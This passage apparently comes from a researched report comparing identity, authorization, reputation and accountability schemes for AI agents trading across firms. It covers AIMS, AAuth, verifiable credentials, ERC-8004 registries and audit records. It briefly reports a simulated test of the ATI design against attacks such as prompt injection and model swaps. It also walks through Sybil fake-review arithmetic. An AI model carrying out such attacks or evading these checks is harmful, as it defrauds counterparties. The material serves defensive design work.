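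### Where the trust domain ends

Kalyanasundaram defends reusing existing standards but objects that workload identity alone is better at identifying which service is calling than for whom and with what consent. Two unrelated firms also have no identity provider in common. If a steel supplier has never configured its systems to trust a manufacturer's issuer, it learns very little from the SPIFFE identifier of the manufacturer's agent. Kalyanasundaram therefore proposes that agents carry verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that any party can check without asking the issuer.

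AIMS handles access across domains by chaining, in which the agent exchanges its token for a grant in its own domain, then presents the grant to the other firm's authorization server. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) specifies a version that depends on an identity provider the other service already trusts for single sign-on. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) declared a related MCP extension stable on 18 June. It lets users log in once through their company's identity provider and reach all the MCP servers the company has approved. Both suit a manufacturer whose staff already use single sign-on to log in to an accounting service, but a steel merchant is unlikely to have set up single sign-on with each customer.

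*Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton and Campbell, 2026), an internet draft revised on 2 November, offers a partial reply for agents that run on a hosting platform. Carleton, Campbell and their three co-authors work for Anthropic, Ping Identity, OpenAI, Okta and Defakto. Carleton (2026) described the organizational problem behind the draft in its first version, published in August. The employee who creates an agent usually has no authority to set up credentials for it at outside services, so nobody does, and all of a customer's agents end up sharing one key.

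The August version gives the mechanics:

1. An administrator records at the supplier's authorization server, once, which issuer vouches for the manufacturer's agents and which permissions go with which roles. No secret changes hands.
2. When an agent needs access, the platform signs a grant containing the issuer's name, the agent's permanent identifier, the intended recipient and an expiry time. It can add properties such as the agent's role.
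3. The agent presents the grant, and the server checks the signature against the issuer's published keys.
4. The server accepts the agent even if it has never encountered it before, applies its own policy and returns an access token.

In Carleton's example, the grant lasts five minutes. Each customer of the platform has a separate issuer, so the supplier also learns which firm's agent is calling. The manufacturer can start a second purchasing agent without asking any supplier to register it.

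Someone still has to complete the first step with each of the twenty suppliers, and a supplier that the agent finds on day 50 won't have an entry for the manufacturer. The grant also covers only agents acting on their own behalf. Carleton and Campbell expect others to combine it with delegation, which would put the agent in the `act` field, but they don't cover that work themselves. The grant alone therefore does not show the supplier that the manufacturer authorized four tonnes.

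The design also lacks some of the protection in AIMS. In the August version, agents have no keys of their own, so anyone can use a stolen grant until it expires. Carleton listed proof of possession as unfinished. When the platform retires an agent, it stops signing grants for that agent but doesn't tell the supplier that the agent is permanently gone.

The November draft of the grant describes itself as "early, exploratory" and has no formal standing at the IETF, but companies have begun using it. Anthropic's announcement of 8 December, *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), calls it an open standard. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that support is in public beta for Claude Tag, which works in Slack channels, and in private beta for Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosting service. The monitoring company Datadog and the analytics company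 PostHog accept the grant at their MCP servers. The two uses that Anthropic describes most fully each stay within one firm's systems. CVS Health connects its agents to its internal servers, and Datadog's agents sign in to Datadog's own.

### How finished the standards are

Lombardo tells practitioners that the standards are written and the protocols mature. That holds for the older parts of AIMS, but several of the parts it relies on are still drafts:

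| Document | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | January 2020 | IETF standards track, published |
| HTTP Message Signatures | February 2024 | IETF standards track, published |
| SPIFFE | In wide use | Specified outside the IETF |
| WIMSE identifier | 03, by August 2026 | WIMSE working group draft |
| Transaction Tokens | 11, by August 2026 | OAuth working group draft |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | 04, May 2026 | OAuth working group draft |
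| AIMS | 03, July 2026 | Adopted by the WIMSE working group |
| Workload Authorization Grant | 02, November 2026 | Individual draft |

The WIMSE group has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. The draft is now the group's own work, but the group can still change it heavily or abandon it. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the OAuth working group met several times in September to examine whether long-standing assumptions hold when agents act with less human involvement.

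### How far NIST and the OpenID Foundation agree

NIST supports the AIMS position for agents that work inside an organization. The project that Booth and colleagues proposed in February would demonstrate how to apply existing identity standards to software agents. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, SCIM and MCP among the candidates. It notes that the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages might. To the steel supplier, the purchasing agent is such an agent, so NIST's endorsement covers the manufacturer's internal systems better than its dealings with suppliers.

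The OpenID Foundation agrees that existing standards can serve today's agents but is less sure about future ones. In *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025), it advises firms deploying agents now to leave security decisions to specialized authentication servers. For highly autonomous agents that make thousands of decisions a day, it calls for "a fundamental rethinking of identity and authorization". Replying to NIST in March, a group at the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the identity infrastructure that agents depend on as "still maturing in its use and deployment". Kalyanasundaram nevertheless cites the white paper in support of extending existing standards. That reading is defensible, because the Foundation wants new work on delegation to build on common standards and fears that each vendor will otherwise develop its own approach.

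### What servers accept today

Low adoption would count against the claim that existing standards are ready. The most often quoted figure comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published by the security company Astrix. Skverer collected 5,205 code repositories from GitHub and had a language model read each one's README. About 53% of the servers relied on static keys or tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth.

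Those percentages have several limitations. About 30% of the advertised 5,200 repositories did not contain a real MCP server, which left a sample of roughly 3,700. The model could not classify the credentials of another 26.4%. An introductory file describes what a developer wrote, which may differ from what anyone runs. Astrix also has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells a remedy for static keys.

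Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested live servers instead. They searched two catalogues of internet-connected machines, sent each candidate an MCP greeting and confirmed 7,973 servers:

| How callers authenticate | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
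| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Almost half of the servers that check callers use static keys. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let anyone read more than 5,000 customer records. Skverer counted published code, while Zhou and colleagues counted running servers, so their figures for OAuth use, 8.5% and 30%, are not evidence that it rose between the two studies.

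*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found in July that 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger study. Padilla was testing what a stranger without credentials could do, so the sample may have included a disproportionate number of open servers. I would not put much weight on the exact share in any of the three studies.

A server can support OAuth and still use it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues were able to run full tests on 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. But their method excluded 316 servers behind strict company access controls, and those may well be better run.

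None of these studies counts how many agents have a workload identity of their own. Lombardo reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let workloads log in to their platforms without static keys, but gives no usage figures. An agent's owner can't always avoid static keys. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that some of the services behind MCP tools don't support OAuth, so the tool has to ask the user for an API key. If the bolt supplier's stock system doesn't support OAuth, the manufacturer still has to store a long-lived key to check bolt prices, even if it follows AIMS throughout its own systems.

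## The case for a new identity layer built for agents

Developers of ordinary software usually know which services it will call, so they can register it with each one and set up its keys and permissions before its first request. Agents find out which services they need as they work. When the usual bolt supplier runs out on day 50, the purchasing agent may have to order from a firm that nobody at the manufacturer has heard of. Hardt (2026) argues in *AAuth Protocol* that a protocol designed for known connections, such as OAuth 2.0, cannot serve such an agent. Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard.

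AAuth would give each agent an identity that any service can check without prior registration. Other proposals would also have agents carry credentials and a public track record, so a stranger can judge whether to do business with them.

### An identifier, a provider and a person server

In OAuth, each authorization server issues its own client identifiers, so an identifier from one supplier means nothing to the next. Workload identity gives a program one name, but mainly within a single firm's systems. AAuth gives every agent instance its own identifier and signing key. The purchasing agent's identifier might be:

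```
aauth:purchasing-7@agent-vendor.example
```

The part after the `@` is the domain of the agent provider, the server that vouches for the agent. Here the provider is the vendor that sold the same agent to four hundred firms, and each firm's copy has its own identifier and key. The vendor publishes its own public keys on its domain. A supplier can use them to check any of the four hundred agents without storing a key for each one.

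A second server, the person server, represents the manufacturer. (AAuth uses "person" for firms as well as people.) The manufacturer chooses this server, which asks the manager for consent and tells suppliers whom the agent is acting for. With an unknown bolt supplier on day 50, the exchange could run like this:

1. The agent already holds an agent token, in which the vendor ties the agent's identifier to its public key. These tokens should last no more than 24 hours, so the agent needs about ninety of them over the whole job.
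2. The agent reads a file on the supplier's website that lists the kind of access it offers. It then requests the price list and signs the request. The supplier fetches the vendor's public keys, checks the token and the signature, and sends the list.
3. The agent asks for trade prices. The supplier refuses with code 401 and asks for a person token. The agent requests one from the manufacturer's person server, which should ask the manager first because the manufacturer has never used this supplier.
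4. The agent tries to place an order. The supplier returns a resource token, a signed description of the access the order requires. The agent takes it to the person server, which obtains any consent it needs and issues an auth token.
5. The agent signs the order and attaches the auth token.

The manager still has to approve the new supplier, but can do so by tapping a notification from the manufacturer's server instead of logging in to the supplier's site. If the manager takes hours to reply, the person server stores the answer and applies it when the agent repeats its request.

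The supplier can choose among five access modes, and Hardt expects most services to use several:

| Access mode | What the supplier learns | Who establishes it | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent is calling | The agent provider | Price list |
| Resource-managed | Which firm it acts for | The supplier's own login page | Existing trade account |
| Person identity | Which firm it acts for | The firm's person server | Trade prices |
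| Person-server authorization | The firm, and what it consented to | The firm's person server | Ordinary order |
| Federated authorization | The firm, and a policy decision | The supplier's access server | Order on credit |

### What the bolt supplier still doesn't know

A person token for the bolt supplier, shortened, might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://ps.rack-maker.example",
  "aud": "https://bolts.example",
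  "sub": "8f14e45f...",
  "cnf": { "jwk": "<the agent's public key>" },
  "exp": 1796122800
}
```

The `sub` value identifies the manufacturer, but only to this supplier. The steel supplier receives a different value, so the two suppliers cannot match their customer records. The token works for at most an hour, and `cnf` ties it to the agent's key.

Hardt says that such a token proves "the same entity again" and does not verify a legal identity. It is useful by a customer's tenth order but gives the supplier very little evidence on the first. Any person server can vouch to any supplier without prior arrangement, so a fraudster can run one too. An optional field names the customer's organization, but the same server provides that name. The supplier might reasonably show trade prices on this evidence but would want more before shipping bolts on credit.

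The token also leaves out the agent's name. Version 11 of AAuth, dated 25 September, removed the `act` field, and in the last three modes no token that the supplier reads identifies the agent or its provider. Hardt wants the manufacturer's relationship with a supplier to survive a change of agent, and doesn't want suppliers to favour one vendor's product. The drawback is that suppliers in these modes cannot block the vendor's product if a fault makes it double every order, although under federated authorization the supplier's access server does receive the agent's name. The supplier also cannot tell from its log which agent placed the order. The buyer's person server holds that record, so in a dispute the supplier would depend on a server that the buyer chose.

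The order itself may also go unprotected, because AAuth's required signature leaves out its contents unless the supplier asks for a digest.

The draft is also inconsistent on who may be an agent provider. Its rationale requires a provider separate from the agent, because an agent that vouched for itself would escape control, but another passage allows a self-hosted agent to issue its own tokens. Even if the provider had to be separate, anyone with a domain could set one up and create as many agents as they liked.

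### Hardt's reasons for leaving OAuth

Hardt gives six reasons not to extend OAuth: its clients have no identity of their own, they must register in advance, anyone who holds a token can use it, services do not prove their identity, it provides no way to oversee an agent's task, and its authorization servers do not federate as AAuth's do. Advocates of existing standards have answers to several of these.

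Hardt's main example of the registration problem is MCP, which adopted OAuth and then needed a way for agents to register themselves automatically. Automatic registration gave each agent a different identifier at every server. MCP's newer web-address identifiers are the same everywhere, which answers much of Hardt's objection, but they usually identify an application rather than one firm's running copy of it. The manager also has to approve access at each supplier's login server, whereas AAuth can bring all the approvals to one place.

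The complaint about stolen tokens is weaker, because DPoP already binds OAuth tokens to a key. Hardt calls DPoP the right choice for existing OAuth systems. AAuth requires proof of possession, which is optional in OAuth. Requiring it could matter in practice, since many MCP servers still accept static keys, but that doesn't take a new protocol.

When the supplier signs the resource token, AAuth gives the manufacturer a signed record of what the supplier asked for. OAuth provides no such record, even under MCP, which ties each token to one server, because the supplier only checks tokens that others have issued.

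OAuth can also carry permission between firms, provided the supplier already trusts the manufacturer's issuer. AAuth removes that condition by letting the supplier accept any person server. But a supplier could also choose to accept any OAuth issuer, and under either protocol it would still have to decide how much to trust an issuer or person server it doesn't know.

The two camps disagree less than they appear to. AAuth uses HTTP Message Signatures and much of OpenID Connect's vocabulary, and a supplier can wrap an existing OAuth token inside an AAuth one. In the first version, from April, Hardt wrote that OAuth remains the right choice where pre-registered clients and browser redirects work well. The acknowledgments in version 11 include Carleton, Parecki and McGuinness, who have all written OAuth-based drafts. Hardt's case is strongest when the parties have no prior relationship, and much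 weaker for the twenty suppliers the manufacturer already knows.

*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) distinguishes Hardt's AAuth from an unrelated proposal of the same name by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, which would extend OAuth. An earlier draft, *AAuth* (White, 2025), which expired in November 2025, shows the approach. The agent asks the user for consent, gives a reason in plain language, and waits for a token over an open connection or by checking back at intervals.

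Hardt's AAuth is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted, although Flanagan reports that it is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation. The April version had no separate person server, and the five modes first appeared in September. Hardt lists four implementations, including one from his own company, Hellō, and calls all four "exploratory".

### Credentials an agent can carry

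A decentralized identifier (DID) does not depend on an agent provider. Its owner creates it from a public key and controls it with the matching private key (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, 2026). Anyone can look up the DID and find a document with the owner's public keys and contact addresses. Many systems keep these documents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single firm controls. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (2025) notes that an agent can replace its keys without asking a certificate authority, which would help an agent that has to run for 90 days.

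Anyone can create a DID, so having one isn't evidence of honesty. To provide that evidence, the agent needs verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that it stores and shows when asked. For example, a credit agency (the issuer) might give the agent (the holder) a credential stating that the manufacturer pays its bills on time, which the agent can show to the bolt supplier (the verifier). *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that the supplier can check the signature against the agency's published key without contacting the agency. But an offline check wouldn't show whether the agency has since withdrawn the credential, so the supplier also needs an up-to-date list of withdrawals.

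The supplier must trust the issuer, too. In *AgentDID* (2026), the issuer first checks which language model the agent runs and whether it can reach the tools it claims to have. The results describe the agent as it was on the day of the test.

The company Indicio already sells a platform that issues credentials to agents, according to Otsuka and colleagues. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes a framework that the identity company Vouched donated in March. The framework's first level accepts ordinary OpenID Connect logins and only the second requires DIDs, which should make adoption easier. The foundation reports early demonstrations in which agents completed purchases, but gives no usage figures.

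### Checking one certificate

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, use certificate authorities instead of a blockchain. Each firm runs its own authority, called an AgentCA, and issues certificates only to its own agents. No central authority sits above them. The purchasing agent's certificate might contain:

```
agent:         <hash of the agent's public key>
organization:  rack-maker
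role:          purchasing
issuer:        rack-maker AgentCA
valid:         1 December 2026 to 8 December 2026
signature:     <made by the rack-maker AgentCA>
```

Before their first deal, the manufacturer and the steel supplier exchange their authorities' public keys. The agent then signs each request and attaches the certificate, and the supplier's checking program goes through these steps:

1. It confirms that the key behind the request matches the agent identifier in the certificate. Someone who had copied the certificate but not the private key would fail here.
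2. It verifies the certificate's signature and confirms that it came from an authority the supplier accepts.
3. It confirms that this authority belongs to the organization named in the certificate. The bolt supplier's authority therefore cannot vouch for the manufacturer's agents.
4. It checks the dates.
5. It checks that the supplier has not blocked the agent or its firm.

If any step fails, the program refuses the request before the supplier's model reads it. With an unknown bolt supplier on day 50, the second step would fail because that supplier has never received the manufacturer's key. ATI lets two firms' agents work together without any earlier contact between them, but only if the firms have already been in touch.

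ATI can also check what is running behind the identity. The agent's token may record its approved model, tools and system prompt (the standing instructions it works under). The calling agent's machine then reports what is running now, and the receiver compares that report with the token. This would expose a replaced model, which a workload identifier alone can miss, but only if the machine's report is accurate.

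Nguyen and Husain tested the design against 14 kinds of attack, adding checks in stages and running 75 trials of most attacks at each stage. The share of attempts stopped rose from 43% to 84% overall. For certificates from an unrecognised authority, it rose from 56% to 100% when they added the certificate checks. The design stopped no model swaps until they added a comparison with the approved model, and then it stopped them all. The share of prompt injections stopped hardly changed, from 51% to 52%, because none of the checks examines the text an agent reads.

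These figures come from a simulation in which all the organizations ran inside one program. The agents used older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the 43% may not hold for current models. One of the rules tested lets an outside organization read records but never write them, so a steel supplier that applied it would refuse every order.

Nguyen and Husain say ATI fills gaps in older standards, but it adds no new cryptography, and its released software uses the same WIMSE token formats as AIMS. Advocates of existing standards could fairly cite ATI as an example of their own approach.

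*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for firms that don't know each other to find and check each other. A central root lists approved registries, each registry checks its applicants, and search services return only agents from approved registries. Several of the researchers work for China's national domain-name registry, and the design resembles the domain-name system. Their prototype handled more than 19,000 registrations a second, which shows that the system can be fast. But a registry that checks only whether applicants control a domain would admit a fraudster with a lookalike address. Someone would also have to run the root, and firms in rival countries might not accept the same operator.

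### Cheap identities and fake reviews

The purchasing agent can check a new bolt supplier's identity perfectly and still not know whether the supplier delivers what it sells. Human buyers often rely on reviews, which work partly because a seller can't easily change its identity. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register new DIDs and copy models at negligible cost. A fake supplier could then take payment, ship nothing and return under another identity. Buyers could refuse to deal with newcomers, but honest new suppliers would then never get a first order.

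Easily created identities also make reviews easy to fake. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. A seller with a hundred identities can post a hundred positive reviews of itself, or as many negative ones about a competitor.

Suppose a supplier has 20 ratings with an average of 60, and buyers require an average of 90. If ratings have no upper limit, one false rating can raise the average to 90. For *n* ratings with a mean of *m* and a target of *t*, that rating must be (*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*, which here is 21 × 90 − 20 × 60 = 690. If the maximum rating is 100, the supplier needs *n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*) false ratings of 100, which here is 20 × 30 / 10 = 60. The maximum therefore helps only if 60 false ratings cost more than the fraud would earn.

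### What the live registries contain

ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, provides an open registry of agents and their reviews. Its contracts went live on 29 January 2026, and outsiders can measure its use because the records are public. An identity registry gives each agent an entry that links to a description of its services, and a reputation registry holds the reviews. A validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no live deployment of it.

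They collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May, covering 173,473 registered agents:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
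| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Only about 12,000 of the registered agents, or 7%, offered any service. The true number may be lower, because the study's abstract refers to "live" services but its analysis counts services that agents declared. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) reports that a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara also found many registrations and little activity.

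*Web3 x AI Agents* (2025, revised with 2026 data) identifies two patterns behind the inflated counts. In one, many wallets register one agent each, which would make sense for people hoping to collect free tokens. In the other, a single wallet registers many agents. Some bulk registration has an innocent explanation. Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to the platform Nookplot had registered 6,975 agents and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

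The share of coordinated reviewers is less certain than the other figures. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their wallets got their first funds from the same source. Unrelated customers of one cryptocurrency exchange can also share a source, so the method may flag some honest reviewers. But the largest groups moved through long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

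The lack of evidence behind reviews is harder to excuse. The standard has an optional field for proof of payment, but hardly anyone fills it in. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there typically use. The only firm rule bars an agent's owner or operator from reviewing it, but an owner can get around that by using a new wallet.

At Base prices, the 60 false ratings in the earlier example would cost about 16 cents. Most real agents have so few reviews that the median agent needed only one top rating to reach a score of 90. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that the reputation system puts no limit on how much a buying agent could lose if it bases payment decisions directly on such a score.

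The ERC-8004 specification warns about Sybil attacks, calls for buyers to choose which reviewers to count instead of relying on the raw average, and leaves scoring to outside services. Those services could develop, but Xiong and colleagues report that the expected reviewer-reputation systems do not yet exist.

An entry can also change owners. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) distinguishes protocol identity from economic identity and finds that ERC-8004 records only protocol identity. The purchasing agent can confirm that a bolt supplier's entry is the one that earned 200 good reviews, but someone else may have bought the entry since then.

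Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a real payment or task and making influence more expensive as the stakes rise. A fraudster could still pay itself from a second wallet and lose little more than the fees. They also recommend limiting each principal's influence, however many addresses it controls. That would deal with the hundred false identities, but someone would first have to find out which person or firm controlled each one.

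## The case for tying every agent to an accountable person or firm

An agent cannot pay damages or appear in court, so a supplier that loses money through one has to reach a person or firm that can. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) calls working out who is liable "perhaps the most compelling reason" to identify an agent that does anything consequential. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) points out that an order placed by an agent can look ordinary even if nobody has established who will answer for it. On this view, keys and tokens matter mainly because they lead to the accountable person or firm.

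### An ID for each running copy

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each agent instance carry an ID with two parts. The first is a unique identifier. For the bicycle-rack maker's copy of the purchasing agent, it might be `vendor-purchaser-v3:8841`, where the number after the colon belongs to that copy alone. The second part is a set of attributes, or links to them. The paper suggests starting with a description of the system, a list of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. If the delivery checker floods the carrier with requests, the carrier can use the creator's ID to trace the checker back to the purchasing agent.

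Digital signatures can show that an ID is genuine and belongs to the program presenting it, but the proposal leaves open whether the ID's issuer deserves trust.

A case in Chan and colleagues' paper involves a user whose agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone service stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records, and the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do the same by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs would mostly save time. A scammer could also break the link by copying text by hand from one instance into a new one, or avoid IDs entirely by running a model at home. The paper recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would let agents without an ID keep using services, perhaps with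 a cap on their requests.

### Identity binding and licence plates

An agent's ID need not name a person or firm. Identity binding, which Chan and colleagues described the following year, adds that name in two steps. The first is to authenticate a legal identity, for example by checking that the manufacturer is a real company and that the purchasing manager works there. The second is to link that identity to the agent or to particular actions it takes.

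They compare this to licence plates and registries, which connect cars to drivers. Binding needn't make the principal's name public, just as a plate doesn't display the driver's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone has a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Flanagan adds that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it, which would limit the loss of privacy.

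A car is in one place at a time, and the police can stop it if it has no plate. But an agent can run in a country whose courts ignore the supplier's request, and its owner can lend its credentials to someone else. As with a car, the registered owner may not be the person who was using it. Chan and colleagues allow for this by letting one agent be tied to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work, the firm, and an insurer that has agreed to cover some of its mistakes.

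### Certificates, incident reports and rollback

A certificate could also show the supplier which tools the agent can use, how capable it is, how much it may do without human review, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. The supplier might care most about human review, since a person who approves large orders could catch a misplaced decimal point.

Nobody can yet certify that an agent will never exceed its budget, and claims about future behaviour may become less reliable the longer the agent runs. Certifiers can also fail. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. Research from 2009 found that sites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified sites, presumably because dubious sites had more to gain from certification.

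Incident reporting would help a vendor learn how its agent affects other people. The vendor can monitor its own servers, but it can't see that its agent has sent malicious code to a supplier. The supplier's agent can see this and could report it. For agents that people run on their own machines, such reports may be the only outside evidence. But agents can also write convincing false reports in bulk, so the operator of a reporting system might accept only reports tied to an accountable person or firm.

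Rollback means voiding or undoing what an agent did. A bank can reverse a payment, and a supplier can cancel an order before it cuts the steel. Once the steel is cut, compensation is probably the better remedy. Sellers may resist rollback because unpredictable cancellations make demand harder to plan for. Rollback could also make buyers careless, since they have less reason to watch their agents if someone else pays to undo the mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest treating rollback like insurance, with the user paying a premium and a share of each loss.

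### From an agent to a registered company

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 asked standard-setters to make derivatives markets more transparent. One result was the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organization. Kech, who runs the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), told the trade publication Trade Treasury Payments that about 3 million LEIs now exist. The verifiable LEI, or vLEI, is a digital version that software can check. Biometric Update's *GLEIF to integrate its vLEI into Finternet Lab’s tools* reports that the International Organization for Standardization has published the vLEI as a standard.

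For the purchasing agent, the links would be:

1. GLEIF authorizes an issuer.
2. The issuer checks the manufacturer's identity and gives the company a credential containing its LEI.
3. The purchasing manager receives a credential for that role in the company.
4. The manager signs a credential for the agent, stating what it may do.

The steel supplier can check every signature in the chain back to GLEIF. With Hardt's AAuth, by contrast, the name of the customer's organization comes from a server the customer chose. The first three links in the chain already exist for people. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026), an individual internet draft, extends the chain from company officers to agents, and GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes an "Agent Mandate Credential" for the same purpose.

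GLEIF has an interest in wider use of its identifier, but it acknowledges one difficulty in its paper. Agents may work in groups, on small tasks and for short periods, so firms would have to issue and cancel credentials constantly. A system that needs a third party to approve each new credential might not keep up.

Another problem is that some firms may not have an LEI. Kech says the LEI has no adoption gap in capital markets, where it began, but a thirty-person maker of bicycle racks doesn't trade derivatives and may never have needed one. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* reports that banks and financial technology firms have tested the vLEI in a prototype for sharing financial data across borders, but GLEIF presents agents only as a possible further use.

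### What delegation records would log

A credential shows who was accountable for an agent when it placed an order, but working out what went wrong also requires a history of what the agents did. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) give the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The request passed through the traveller's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the traveller can't tell which of them was at fault.

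Their draft proposes four kinds of record:

| Record | What it logs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals, refusals and conversations between agents | The manager tells the agent to keep the factory in steel |
| Action | A call to a tool or service, at the point where it takes effect | The agent orders four tonnes |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, and its limits | The agent authorizes the delivery checker |
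| Authorization transition | Each change in permission | The manager cuts the budget |

Adapted to the delivery checker, the draft's sample delegation record would look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-31",
  "trace_id": "steel-order-12",
  "parent_id": "act-30",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-12T14:05:00Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": { "type": "agent", "id": "purchasing-agent" },
  "delegatee": { "type": "agent", "id": "delivery-checker" },
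  "scope": ["track-deliveries"],
  "constraints": { "expires_at": "2026-12-24T00:00:00Z" }
}
```

All records about the same job share a `trace_id`, and each record's `parent_id` points to the event that led to it. The supplier and the carrier write their own records, so an investigator needn't rely on the agent's account. For important actions, a separate service can register the record in a log that accepts new entries but never changes old ones, so nobody can later deny that the record existed or change it undetected.

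None of this is a standard yet. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May request to the IETF for a session that could lead to a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but held an AUDIT session at its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda set aside half an hour for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter, and ruled out presentations of draft solutions. The record formats come from version 01 of the draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, dated 7 September. No working group has adopted that draft, and its field names are placeholders.

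### Tracing a duplicate order

Suppose the four tonnes of tube that the purchasing agent ordered on day 12 arrive on 18 December, as agreed. The next morning, the delivery checker misreads the carrier's tracking data and reports that the load is lost. The purchasing agent orders another four tonnes, and the manufacturer receives a second invoice for $5,800. If everyone has kept the proposed records, an investigator could work backwards:

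1. The supplier's record shows that the purchasing agent signed the second order on the manufacturer's behalf, with a valid permission to place orders.
2. The agent's credential leads to the registered company and to the purchasing manager who authorized the agent.
3. The authorization records show that the manager hadn't withdrawn or reduced that permission.
4. The order's `parent_id` leads to the checker's message about a lost load, and the delegation record shows that the purchasing agent started the checker.
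5. The carrier's record shows that it had told the checker the load was delivered.

The manufacturer must answer to the supplier because its agent placed the order within the permission it had been given. The carrier did nothing wrong. The manufacturer might try to recover the money from the vendor, but the records don't settle that claim. It depends on the vendor's contract and on whether the checker misread the data because of a defect or because the manager set it up badly.

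The result also depends on the carrier's cooperation. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or all the operators collude.

### What the law says about the second invoice

In the United States, the manufacturer couldn't avoid paying merely because no human placed the order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. Its official commentary treats such software as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. A supplier that can't show whose agent placed the order may therefore be unable to enforce the contract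 against anyone.

The manufacturer could still argue that the order was a mistake. American courts usually excuse a one-sided mistake only if the other party had reason to know about it or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A supplier that received two orders for the same steel a week apart might assume that the manufacturer was selling more bicycle racks.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a well-known Canadian case on losses caused by bad information, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but it is hard to imagine a higher court accepting the airline's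 argument.

A vendor may be liable too. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed in July 2024 on the theory that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. The court had not yet decided whether the vendor was liable.

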